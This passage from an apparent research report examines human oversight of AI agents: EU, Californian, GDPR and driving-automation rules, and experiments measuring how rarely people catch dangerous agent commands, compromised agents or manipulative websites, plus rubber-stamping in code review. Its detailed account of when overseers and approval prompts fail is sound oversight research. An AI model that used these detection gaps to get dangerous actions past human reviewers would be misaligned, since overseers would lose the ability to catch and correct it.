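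A regulator might still argue that oversight isn't "effective" if overseers rarely catch anything, but would need a measure of effectiveness, which the article doesn't provide. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which cover items such as whether a stop button exists, with studies of whether overseers detect errors. Checklists are cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass them. Studies are expensive, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. The paper also warns that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

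The fifth paragraph is stricter than the fourth because it requires people to do the checking, not just be able to. It covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Two people looking at the same misleading photograph will often make the same mistake, so more false matches will get past both than the 4% expected if each independently caught 80%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

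### The deployer's choice of overseer

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is a test of knowledge and authority at the time of appointment. For an overseer facing 400 prompts an hour, "support" is probably the most useful word, since it is hard to see how an employer could support someone's judgment without giving them time to use it. No court appears to have interpreted the word yet.

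The European Commission's *Article 26* also imposes duties on the deploying organisation as a whole. The organisation must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a serious enough risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The phrase "reason to consider" resembles constructive notice. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. In a dispute about a missed cue, the logs may be the best evidence of what the system did and when, though they may not show what was on the overseer's screen.

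Many people who supervise agents fall outside these articles. In a legal summary in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the law professor Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that overseers may be employees or outside contractors, but that people using AI privately have no duty to oversee it. Lauber-Rönsberg leaves open how the rules should apply to more autonomous agents. Managing a course website's servers is not a high-risk use, so the articles would have required nothing of Grigorev. They would probably apply to a recruiter whose agent reads applications and sends out rejections.

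### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

Even the recruiter's employer has no Article 26 duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

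A system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Few agents will stay exempt for long if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, because developers do this often. It isn't obvious whether it counts when the user interface stays the same.

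The omnibus also weakened a training duty. Since February 2025, the Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An employer can therefore comply with this article even if its overseer understands very little about AI.

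The European Commission released a first draft of its guidelines on the high-risk rules on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements and obligations to later guidelines. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that putting a human in the process does not stop a system from being high-risk.

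Harmonised standards will matter more to engineers. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's research service, the JRC, says the oversight standard should define criteria for testing whether oversight measures prevent harm, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, for comment in August 2026 and says the German comment period closed on 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on reaction times, overload, cases where nobody could intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. It divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert,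 and retrospective review.

A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight. It is unlikely to fill the gap because, according to the JRC, a document containing only guidance cannot support the legal presumption.

The Spanish guide, from AESIA, goes furthest towards testing whether overseers notice errors. It suggests a "forced error" mode, for test environments only, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The guide does not specify what share of such errors a doctor must catch.

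### Where a human reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Under California's rules on automated decisions and Europe's data protection law, having a human reviewer can exempt a decision entirely. This gives businesses an incentive to appoint reviewers who don't actually review anything, an incentive the AI Act doesn't create. Regulators and judges have therefore had to define how much review is enough.

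The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with that part. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business that makes them without "human involvement" must tell people beforehand and usually let them opt out. To count as involved, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

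1. They know how to interpret and use the technology's output.
2. They "review and analyze" the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The first condition in California's definition requires knowledge, and the third requires authority. The second requires the person to have actually done the analysis, which Article 14(4) does not. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in five minutes has not analysed them, whatever their training and job title. A recruiter who studies each application but overlooks the same error every time still counts as fully involved, because the definition allows for missed errors.

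Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under the main exceptions, they can still demand human intervention. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

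The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, partly because two members of a specialist team in Kraków had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than "purely symbolic", and had not explained what qualifications or knowledge they had.

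Under this ruling, a deployer takes a risk if it relies on the number of people who sign off. Two people can rubber-stamp a decision as easily as one, and Uber had to produce evidence that its reviewers hadn't. A deployer in that position would want records of what each reviewer looked at, how long they took and what training they had. A high approval rate would be weak evidence of rubber-stamping by itself, since most of the proposed decisions may have been right. The court was deciding whether a human had really taken part, and a reviewer can do that and still be wrong.

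### What a driver may ignore

Rules on driving automation define the duty to notice more precisely, because engineers had to decide when a person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road. The best-known classification, J3016 from the standards body SAE International, has no legal force of its own, but legislators and carmakers use its levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly supervises it. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user" who can stop supervising but must remain receptive.

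J3016 defines receptivity as a person's ability to "reliably and appropriately focus his/her attention in response to a stimulus". It gives the example of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people notice without monitoring it. A receptive user must therefore be awake, but has no duty to look for trouble and only has to respond once something has drawn their attention.

The user of a Level 3 driving system is expected to respond to two things. The first is a request to intervene, after which the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The second is an evident failure of the vehicle, whether or not the system has issued a request. If part of the steering linkage breaks and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and take over. If the glass drops out of a side mirror on a clear highway, a receptive user may well not notice and has done nothing wrong. A fault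 is not "evident" if only someone already watching would see it. The user also doesn't have to notice that the software has misjudged another car, because that would require supervising the system.

For agents, this distinction separates cues that interrupt people from cues that merely appear. An agent that freezes or fills the screen with red errors is like the broken steering. The developers who ignored their agents' reasoning but reacted to unusually long runs behaved as receptive users. The unpacking of Grigorev's archive looks more like the mirror glass, since it presumably did nothing to draw his attention from another task. He could be excused for missing it under a Level 3 standard but not under a Level 2 standard, and turning off an agent's permission checks does not make it a Level 3 system.

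An approval prompt resembles an automated car's request to intervene, but that request nearly always means that the driver must act, while users approve the vast majority of prompts without any harm. After enough harmless approvals, users stop treating the prompt as an urgent warning.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 narrows the human's duty further. A vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", so a car that needs somebody watching to be safe can't qualify as self-driving. While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The car can end that arrangement with a transition demand, a signal to take over within a set period. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to take control,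 and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. A user who hasn't taken over by the end of the period can lose the immunity for what happens afterwards.

The Act has no equivalent of J3016's evident failures. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose 2022 report led to the Act, concluded that a user-in-charge should have to respond only to a transition demand. This makes blame much easier to assign, because an investigator needs to know only whether the car issued a demand and whether the user had time to respond. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

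Regulators can measure this sort of readiness. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, normally gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. The car must also keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movements. A deployer could similarly check that an overseer is at the desk and awake.

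The rest of the British approach would be harder to copy because it works only if the machine reliably detects the situations that need a human. TechDispatch (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, identifies as flawed the assumption that automated systems will transfer control to people when something atypical happens. A developer who can't build a dependable alarm must rely on an overseer who watches continuously, or on limits that make the dangerous action impossible.

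### The rules compared

| Rule | What it tests | What the person must notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Knowledge and authority | Nothing specific, though detecting anomalies is an aim |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate checks by two qualified people | Whether a biometric match is right |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Knowledge and authority, when appointed | Nothing specific |
| California, "human involvement" | Knowledge, authority and a real review | Nothing specific |
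| GDPR, "meaningful" oversight | Competence, authority and a real review | Nothing specific |
| SAE J3016, Level 3 | Presence and receptivity | Requests to intervene and evident failures |
| UK user-in-charge | Presence and readiness to take over | Transition demands |

None of these rules sets a detection rate. The numbers they contain are for people, months of logs or seconds of warning. A rate would mean little without a list of the dangers it covers and the conditions of the test. A law that covers both exam marking and border control could hardly specify those for every system. In Europe, the draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias is the most likely place for a rate to appear. For now, a deployer who wants a rate has to choose it and decide which dangerous actions it covers.

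## How often people notice dangerous or faulty agent actions

Four experiments and a browser game have tested whether people notice dangerous or faulty agent actions. The share they caught ranged from about 5% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from what the researchers asked people to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that controlled research on oversight mostly uses artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and some version of that complaint applies to each of these results. The rarity of the danger is another important influence, and the best evidence on it comes from older research in which people searched for things like tumours in X-rays and weapons in luggage.

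### Dangerous commands at an approval prompt

The largest controlled experiment is Anthropic's, published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

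With this many testers, chance would plausibly move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger worry, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Someone who sees the whole environment as disposable may approve a command they would refuse on their own laptop. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but a tester who thinks the job is to finish some programming could also see refusals as a waste of time. On balance, the experiment probably understates how well developers protect things they care about, though nobody has measured by how much.

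Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused safe prompts, so the published numbers are consistent with two very different findings about human attention. If the testers also refused 13.6% of the safe prompts, their 143 refusals were no better than chance. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code users do in real work, they could tell dangerous prompts from safe ones to some extent but rarely refused the dangerous ones.

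The company also stood to benefit from a low human score, which helped its case for making the classifier the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, so there is little reason to doubt the count. But the announcement describes the commands only as "clearly dangerous" and doesn't break them down by type, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous prompt early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who met it after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures describe different people. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

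The browser game has far more data and much less control. scalex.dev collected 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, and the average player missed about a third of the threats. The rates varied by the kind of danger:

| Kind of danger | Missed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as erasing the disk | 11.7% | 88.3% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% | 76.2% |
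| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| Reaching beyond the task, such as reading stored credentials | 35.0% | 65.0% |

Players caught threats most often when the command itself looked alarming. They missed 52.5% of the threats that ran a script stored elsewhere in the project, compared with 28.4% of other threats in the same category.

Some of those catches came from blanket suspicion. Players also blocked harmless actions, including 45% of the time when a command cleared out old build files and 59% of the time when the agent changed an internal download address. The game's author singled out these bad cases, so the average false-alarm rate was presumably lower. Some of the misses are also debatable. Nearly half of players let the agent read a type of settings file where only some developers keep secrets such as passwords. The players were volunteers who could play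 again, so some had probably seen the threats before.

Players caught 88% of obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones. Both groups were answering a coding agent's prompts, but the players were looking for threats and saw many of them. The testers had other work to do and encountered a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones.

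### Faults in finished work

Reviewing an agent's finished work allows more time, and *Looks Fine to Me* is the most detailed experiment on it. Each of the 36 participants used an agent to write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts, or 39%.

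That average depends heavily on which six bugs were used. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task, where the agent's code ignored refunds, but only 8% of those in a task about scheduling conflicts. The difference surprised the researchers, who hadn't seen it when they piloted the tasks. A deployer that tested its own reviewers with different bugs could easily get an average of 20% or 60%.

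In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would find few of their mistakes. Asking how thoroughly they had checked might do slightly better. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the one they caught.

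Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra five minutes must have been spent correcting the code and testing it again after they noticed the defect, so the difference doesn't by itself show that reviewers should slow down.

The researchers also traced where each attempt went wrong. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but it was often generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 attempts, and recognised what it meant in 30 of those.

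This comes close to measuring how often people notice a problem when they can see the evidence. These participants were quite good at noticing such problems but much worse at deciding what to test. The task description mentioned refunds, so a manager could fairly expect a reviewer to test them in an ordinary review. *Looks Fine to Me* gives less reason to expect reviewers to run the right test for a bug that 92% of participants left in place.

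A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure prompts closer scrutiny and one success is enough to undo it, though they call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people. The drop to 9% also casts doubt on this explanation. Participants had fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so the rate should have returned to about that level if the effect had simply worn off.

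Learning about their own mistakes seems to have helped participants more. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement. One participant suspected "a trap in the questions" after learning of a failure and checked more thoroughly from then on. That is reasonable in an experiment but would be hard to keep up over months of work.

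### Compromised agents and manipulative websites

In two other experiments, someone was trying to mislead the agent or its user. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, recruited 303 people, most of whom used AI often, through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each did three of nine tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email and preparing a medical report. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing.

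The researchers emphasise that 8.6% of people noticed a problem, but that figure covers only the group with the weakest warning, a notice at the start of the session. The rate was 20% for people who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25% for people whose work stopped for an alert when the output was suspicious. Across all participants, it was 14.1%. The researchers report that only 2.7% correctly identified what had gone wrong, apparently again in the group with the weakest warning.

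The paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. It describes three groups of about 100 people each in its method, but reports groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results. Elsewhere it counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. One explanation is that 8.6% and 14.1% are shares of tasks, not people. If so, it would be wrong to say that more than nine in ten people noticed nothing.

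Every task also contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A participant who found everything questionable would have scored 100%. Because the question came at the end of a session of about 40 minutes, some participants may have forgotten earlier suspicions.

The effect of the stronger alert varied by task. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 6% to 40% when the agent was writing a cover letter, and from 10% to 50% when it was searching the web. It helped much less with email (9% to 15%) and travel booking (8% to 15%). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a person can look over a letter quickly but has to work through an itinerary. The alert group had only about 20 people per task, so 15% is about three people. Participants rated the medical report as the most serious task but noticed the attack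 on it just 7.3% of the time, so knowing that an error would be grave evidently did not help them find it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied milder dangers from shopping, social media and video sites designed to push visitors into sharing data or buying things. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and oversaw Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, on another eight. To oversee it, they watched recordings, which they could pause, allow to continue, or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

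The paper's text credits oversight with better results in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Even that flatters the overseers. When the researchers had tested Operator alone, it had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself, so in those tasks a person could usually succeed by letting the recording run. In the other five, Operator had stopped to ask its user for confirmation, and these are a better test of the human:

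| Kind of manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so one person's choice changes it by about nine points. On average, participants avoided 54% of these five manipulations when overseeing an agent and 33% when working alone. Being asked to confirm seems to have made them look at something they would otherwise have accepted.

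They did not become more aware of the manipulation, however. Across all the tasks, participants said they noticed no manipulation 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided the manipulation without identifying it. Tang and colleagues also found that many struggled to work out why the agent acted as it did, which left less attention for the website. A deployer that counts only outcomes would overestimate how much these overseers noticed.

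### Why people miss rare dangers

None of these experiments changed how common the danger was while keeping everything else the same. Psychologists have often done this with visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other objects. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern in letter searches, driving hazards, baggage screening and medical images.

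People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from a non-target, or because they start to demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let z be the function that converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Then:

- sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

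The invented overseer catches 80% of 20 dangerous actions and stops 5% of 980 safe ones. The z values are 0.84 and −1.64, so sensitivity is about 2.5 and the threshold is 0.4. If the threshold rises to about 1.2 and sensitivity stays the same, the catch rate drops to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.6%. The overseer then misses ten dangerous actions instead of four, but raises only six false alarms instead of 49. This is an improvement unless a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

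*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a large shift, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no statistically significant change. The shift did not differ significantly between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). Smaller experiments tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals favoured dramatic results, so the true shift could be smaller.

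The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Someone approving an agent's commands gets similar feedback, because nearly every approved command runs without visible harm. The comparison isn't exact, since some harm from a bad approval appears only weeks later.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation, based on 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, many misses happen because the person is thinking about something else and never makes a decision about the evidence. An older objection is that some people see the target but press the wrong key out of habit, since they often catch the error if allowed to correct their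 last answer. All three causes could operate at an approval prompt, but telling overseers to be more suspicious would help mainly with the threshold.

The study closest to real oversight took place in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session. Each of the 15 cancers missed during normal work was found by at least one radiologist in the session.

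Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts differed in setting as well as prevalence, since the first took place in a clinic and the second in a laboratory. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' scans in the clinic, where they did worse. A higher threshold alone doesn't quite explain it either. If sensitivity had stayed the same, the false positive rate should have been about 10% in the clinic, compared with 27% in the laboratory, but the clinic's rate was 20%. With only 50 healthy cases, the discrepancy may be chance, or an ordinary working day may also make people worse at the task.

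Even rarer targets may be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game about spotting illegal items found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely tracked how often each particular item appeared. An overseer might therefore be alert to weekly file deletions and still overlook the first attempt to copy customer records to an outside address. The game doesn't separate rarity from unfamiliarity, though, because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items.

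Researchers have had trouble reducing the low-prevalence effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls "particularly stubborn". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including slowing people down and having two people search together, and that only one raised detection. That method, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

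A person searching an image usually knows what the target looks like, while an agent's overseer has to work out what a command will do, so the exact percentages from visual search may not hold for approval prompts. The direction of the effect is easier to trust because it holds for letters, luggage and mammograms, and for experts as well as novices.

### What else separates the figures

Rarity can explain only part of the gap between the 88% caught in the game and the 13.6% caught by Anthropic's testers. In the 2005 experiment, people's detection rate fell by 23 percentage points when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of half. Even a 40-point drop from 88% would have left Anthropic's testers catching nearly half of the dangerous commands.

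Warning probably accounts for some of the rest. The game's players were told what to look for, while the testers didn't know their refusals were being measured. In the study by Li and colleagues, people also noticed more when the warning was stronger, but three-quarters of the answers in the group with the interrupting alert still reported nothing unusual. If an employer tells overseers once, at induction, that agents can be dangerous, that warning is closer to the notice at the start of the session, which only 24% of the people who received it recalled.

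The game's players were racing a clock, and they missed more towards the end of a run, perhaps because they were tired or hurrying to fit in a few more commands. Yet they did much better than the people in Li and colleagues' experiment, who had several minutes for each task. Extra time helps little when people don't know there is anything to find. Participants in Microsoft's interface studies, described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), also missed small but consequential errors in an agent's long activity log.

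The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals did slightly worse than other people, which they call the "expert's paradox". But in the group with the weakest warning, the detection rates were 6.8% for professionals and 9.6% for others, a difference that could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that their skills didn't help. Knowing Python helps a person see that a billing function ignores refunds, but it may not help much in noticing that someone has tampered with the agent's instructions. Experts also seem to miss more problems when problems are rare, so a specialist may understand more of the cues but still stop looking for them.

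The experiments also used different definitions of success. Anthropic's testers had to refuse a prompt. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to fix the defect, so four who recognised a problem but didn't resolve it counted as failures. Li and colleagues counted a vague suspicion reported afterwards as success, even if the participant had let the attack succeed. Tang and colleagues counted anyone who escaped manipulation, whether or not they had noticed it. Only Anthropic's experiment and the game measured a catch rate in the usual sense.

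### Which figure fits which overseer

| Source | What people were doing | How common the danger was | Result | Closest real overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with occasional prompts | One prompt per session | 13.6% refused; about 5% after 50 prompts | A developer approving prompts during other work |
| scalex.dev | Hunting for threats against a clock | About 34% of commands | About two-thirds caught | A reviewer who expects an attack |
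| *Looks Fine to Me* | Checking finished code | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% fixed | A programmer accepting an agent's work |
| Li and colleagues | Delegating office and everyday tasks | Every task | 8.6% to 25% noticed something | An ordinary user with no security role |
| Tang and colleagues | Watching a browser agent | Every task | 25% to 82% avoided when the agent asks | A consumer answering requests for confirmation |
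| Evans and colleagues | Reading mammograms at work | About 1% of cases | 70% found | A specialist whose main job is to find rare faults |

Anthropic's 13.6% figure, despite its weaknesses, is the most relevant one for a developer who answers prompts while thinking about something else. It may be too low for real developers, who have more to lose than the testers did. But dangerous commands are probably rarer in their work than one per session, which lowers the catch rate. A deployer with no data of its own would be unwise to assume that a distracted developer will catch even half of the dangerous commands.

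The game's figure applies to an overseer who has just learned that an attack is under way and is checking each command for it, but it is too optimistic for ordinary days. For a company that employs people solely to review agent actions, the radiologists are a better guide. They had years of training and a single task, and still missed three cancers in ten. The company's reviewers may do worse, because agents' dangerous actions are more varied than tumours and the reviewers will have had less practice at recognising them.

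A 39% detection rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who accepts finished code, if the faults are subtle and the automatic checks pass. The rate ranged from 17% to 57% depending on skill, so who reviews the code probably matters, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The 39% figure is weak evidence about prompts, because the overseer usually can't run tests before answering them.

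Li and colleagues' figures apply to people who use an agent for email or recruitment and have no particular reason to suspect it. The figures measure suspicion, not refusal, so these users might stop a smaller share of attacks. Tang and colleagues' results apply better to an agent that pauses at sensitive moments, but they vary so much between kinds of manipulation that the average is of little use for any one kind.

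Alexey Grigorev was half-watching an agent that ran commands without waiting for his approval, and no figure in the table was measured under those conditions. The people who watched recordings of Operator were in the most similar position, but they had a pause button and no other task. A rate measured at an approval prompt is probably too high for him, because he had to interrupt the command rather than answer a question about it.

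## Rubber-stamping in code review and content moderation

Researchers know which actions in an experiment are dangerous because they planted them. A manager looking back over a month of approvals usually has only a log of who approved what and when, and must work out from it whether anyone examined the work. This problem arose in code review and content moderation before it arose in agent oversight. In both fields, people approve or reject large numbers of items, and software records each decision.

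Code review usually happens through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone other than its author is supposed to check before anyone merges it into the main version. On GitHub, which hosts most of the public projects that researchers study, a reviewer can approve the pull request, ask for changes or comment without doing either.

### Four signs and how they mislead

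An approval rate near 100% can be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it is also the right rate when nearly everything is safe. In that case, a manager who demanded more refusals would get only false alarms. The approvals themselves can't show whether the work is safe. Merge rates have the same weakness. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that developers in Galaxy, a community that builds software for scientists, merged 86.8% of pull requests that had a requested reviewer and 86.3% of those that didn't. Perhaps the reviewers made no difference, or perhaps people requested them for riskier changes and the reviewers fixed the problems.

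An overseer's refusal rate is more informative when compared with a known error rate. Suppose an independent audit finds that 4% of an agent's actions are wrong, and the overseer refuses 1% of all actions. Even if every refusal was correct, the overseer caught only a quarter of the errors. In general, the share of errors caught can't be higher than the refusal rate divided by the error rate. But a refusal rate that matches the error rate doesn't show that the overseer caught the errors. An overseer who refuses 4% of actions may have caught every error, or may have caught only a tenth of them and used the other refusals on correct actions.

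The error rate has to be measured independently of the overseer's own decisions, using a second expert, later failures or seeded faults. For a rough example, InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's figures showing that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI code reviewer. If all the changes in that 54% deserved a comment, and earlier changes were about as good, people had previously commented on at most 30% of the changes that needed it. Both assumptions are shaky. Anthropic sells the tool, and a comment can be worth making without being a reason to reject the change.

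A manager can set a minimum time per item, below which nobody could have read it. Looking for two groups in the recorded times is a better way to set this minimum than guessing. Wu and colleagues did something similar with their survey of developers, which they had designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. The completion times of people recruited through social media and referrals fell into two groups, so the researchers discarded the 251 responses that took less than about 13 minutes.

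Most logs record when an item arrived and when someone decided on it, but not how long they spent reading it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that as reviewers gained experience with agents' pull requests, their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while they wrote fewer comments. The requests had probably spent longer in a queue.

Counting comments is also an imperfect way to detect rubber-stamping. Silence is common even when people review each other's code. In a blog post about a study at Cisco, Conley notes that 61% of 300 sampled reviews found no defects. Comments can also lack substance or come from a machine. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) had to count "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* because they couldn't reliably separate such remarks from real criticism.

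*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an engineer at a London financial software company who approved eight connected pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. One of the company's engineers explained that AI agents draft such reviews, and that the engineer checks the findings and decides what to post. The length of those reviews is therefore almost no evidence of how carefully a person examined the code.

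### A 600-line change approved in 40 seconds

Suppose a log shows that a reviewer approved a 600-line change 40 seconds after its author opened the pull request. Google's review software has labelled changes of 300 to 999 lines "large", according to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017). Even at one second a line, which is quick for skimming, 600 lines take ten minutes, so the reviewer can't have read the whole change in those 40 seconds.

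Finding faults takes much longer than reading. The best-known figures come from a study at Cisco, described in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Reviewers found fewer defects per line as changes got bigger. The article recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, and no more than 400, at a speed below 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 72 minutes for 600 lines and covers fewer than six lines in 40 seconds.

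Those figures are observational, and large changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, addressed some of these problems by analysing two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and controlling for factors such as programmer ability. They also found that faster reviews removed a smaller share of defects. Their programmers were reviewing their own work, so the exact speeds may not apply to reviewing someone else's code. A manager also shouldn't use the Cisco limit as a minimum reading time, because a person who spends half an hour on 600 lines has gone faster than the article advises but isn't rubber-stamping.

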